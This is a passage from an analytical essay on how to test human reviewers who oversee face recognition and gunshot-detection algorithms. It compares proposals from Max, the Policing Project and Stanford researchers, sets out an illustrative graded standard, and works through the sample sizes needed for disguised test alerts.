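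Green's own remedy requires that measurement. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify the choice in writing and run experiments, first with members of the public and then with the staff who will use it, to show that people can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then approve or reject the plan, much as the city council in Cambridge, Massachusetts, votes on surveillance technology. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a more optimistic framework for oversight but also calls for ways to evaluate whether that oversight works.

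The second conclusion is harder to answer. More accurate reviewers make face recognition more acceptable without removing the objection that it lets the state track people. A pass mark can't settle that dispute, but if the agency has to suspend the system when its reviewers fail as a group, the mark can at least avoid making one employee the scapegoat.

### Three proposals for testing

Max, the Policing Project at New York University's law school, and a group of Stanford researchers have each proposed something more specific than "human oversight".

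The Policing Project's *Why Testing Face Recognition Technology Is Critical* compares a face recognition system to a racing car. NIST tests the algorithm, which is like testing the engine. A scenario test is like putting a driver in the car on a practice track, and an operational test is like measuring them both in a race. Police face searches need operational tests that use the agency's own photographs, database and reviewers. Image quality alone can greatly change the result. In NIST's tests, the best algorithm made seven times as many errors on poor images as on good ones. No agreed protocol for operational tests existed when the Policing Project wrote, and it wanted Congress to have NIST develop one.

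Ho, Black and colleagues add in *Evaluating Facial Recognition Technology* that two agencies can get different results from the same software and the same photographs. Amazon recommended that police accept only matches with a confidence of at least 99%, while one sheriff's office said it used no threshold.

One proposal is to use randomised tests to measure how people respond to the software. An agency could tell only some reviewers that an algorithm had selected a face. If those reviewers are more willing than the others to declare a match, they are relying on the software too much. Another test would shuffle the confidence scores to see whether reviewers notice uncertainty. It would be safer to run this test on closed cases with known answers, because a false score in a live investigation could send police after the wrong person.

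| | Max | Policing Project | Ho and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| System | ShotSpotter | Police face searches | Face recognition in any setting |
| What to test | Reviewers, without their knowledge, and the algorithm | Software and reviewer together, in real use | Software on the user's own images, and its effect on decisions |
| Who tests | The company and independent scientists | The agency or outside experts | Vendors, users and auditors |
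| Main pressure to comply | Courts exclude the evidence | Legislation | Purchase contracts |

Max's plan is closest to PCAST's. It would measure false positives, false negatives, repeatability and reproducibility, and researchers would publish their test plan in advance so that nobody could omit a bad result unnoticed. Its weakness is that it depends on judges, who have admitted ShotSpotter evidence many times without a reported hearing on its reliability. A city has more immediate power because it can refuse to renew the contract. Ho and colleagues also want customers to retest a system after the vendor updates it, which courts could hardly organise.

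All three leave open what should happen to an individual reviewer who does badly.

### An illustrative standard, graded by consequence

The following standard is an illustration, not an existing rule. It combines parts of these proposals and requires more of reviewers when the likely consequences are more serious.

| What may follow from the decision | Tests | Who sees the results |
| --- | --- | --- |
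| Someone on site looks again | Entry test and competency test | The employer |
| Police respond or stop someone | The same, plus disguised test alerts | The public, for the group as a whole |
| An arrest, a search warrant or testimony | The same, plus a second reviewer who doesn't know the first answer | The defence, for the individual |

Applicants would first take an entry test, judging images or recordings without the software. This would exclude people who are poor at the basic task before anyone pays to train them. The test material would match the job, so applicants for a gun-detection job would judge images of guns, phones and umbrellas rather than faces.

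The competency test would use the algorithm, including its real mistakes, and the time limit reviewers have at work. The agency would set the pass mark with the override inequality, using its own written judgement of how much worse one kind of error is than the other.

On live shifts, reviewers would receive disguised test alerts, some showing real guns and some not, and the software would keep these alerts from reaching the police. For each reviewer, the employer would record every test answer and the share of live alerts overridden. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends comparing that share with the machine's measured error rate, because someone who never overrides a machine known to make errors isn't reviewing it.

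A reviewer who failed the test would first work under supervision and take a second test. A reviewer who failed again would stop confirming alerts alone until they had retrained and passed a new competency test. All reviewers would retest after a major software update.

Disclosure would meet the most resistance. SoundThinking has argued in court that its reviewers' identities and qualifications have "no bearing on the content or credibility" of its evidence. That can't be right when the evidence of gunfire depends on a reviewer's judgement. The company has a better case for protecting recordings and software, but Max points out that judges routinely protect trade secrets with confidentiality orders. Official forensic practice has not always been a good model for disclosure either. PCAST's presentation *Forensic Science in the Criminal Courts* called on the Justice Department to withdraw testimony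 guidelines that forbade examiners from giving empirical evidence about accuracy.

Finally, the reviewer needs the power to stop a response. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets the EU's oversight rule as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not merely be present. At Kenwood High School, this would have meant that a cancellation went automatically to the police dispatcher and to everyone who had received the alert, including the principal.

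Even a reviewer who passes every test cannot control which alerts arrive. In a small experiment with an AI system that sorted documents, *Beyond accuracy* (2026) found that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach the reviewer. If a vendor makes its gun detector more sensitive, the same reviewer will face more false alerts and send more of them to the police, even though the reviewer's skill has not changed. A contract should therefore require the vendor to report such changes.

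### How many test alerts it takes

Suppose a reviewer normally confirms 2% of false alerts, and the agency wants to know if the rate has risen to 6%. If 10 of every 1,000 alerts are real and the reviewer confirms 95% of those 10, that rise would cut the share of confirmed alerts that are real from 32% to 14%.

The usual approximation for the number of false test alerts needed is:

*n* = [1.645√(*p*₀(1 − *p*₀)) + 0.842√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))]² ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₀)²

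In this formula, *p*₀ is the normal error rate and *p*₁ is the rate the agency wants to detect. The number 1.645 limits the chance of wrongly flagging a reviewer to 5%, and 0.842 gives an 80% chance of catching one whose error rate has risen to *p*₁.

| Change to detect | Test alerts needed per reviewer |
| --- | --- |
| False confirmations rise from 2% to 10% | 37 false alerts |
| False confirmations rise from 2% to 6% | 116 false alerts |
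| False confirmations rise from 2% to 4% | 391 false alerts |
| Missed real alerts rise from 5% to 15% | 44 real alerts |

The approximation gives slightly too few alerts because a reviewer can't make a fraction of a mistake. An exact calculation for the rise from 2% to 6% gives 131 false alerts, and a reviewer is flagged for confirming six or more. Reviewing all 131 at 45 seconds each would take just over an hour and a half. A gunshot reviewer who received five per shift would finish in about five weeks.

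An agency shouldn't dismiss someone for a single flag. If it tests 20 reviewers who are all still at 2%, it has a 63% chance of flagging at least one by bad luck. Requiring a second failure reduces the risk for each reviewer from about 5% to 0.2%, but the agency will then catch only about 65% of those who really have slipped to 6%.

Sending reviewers five disguised test alerts a day works for a busy monitoring centre. A school official who sees only a few alerts a week would notice them, and spreading them out would take years. A fixed set of 131 false images, mixed with pictures of real guns, would suit that official better. Reviewing the false images would take about 22 minutes at ten seconds each.
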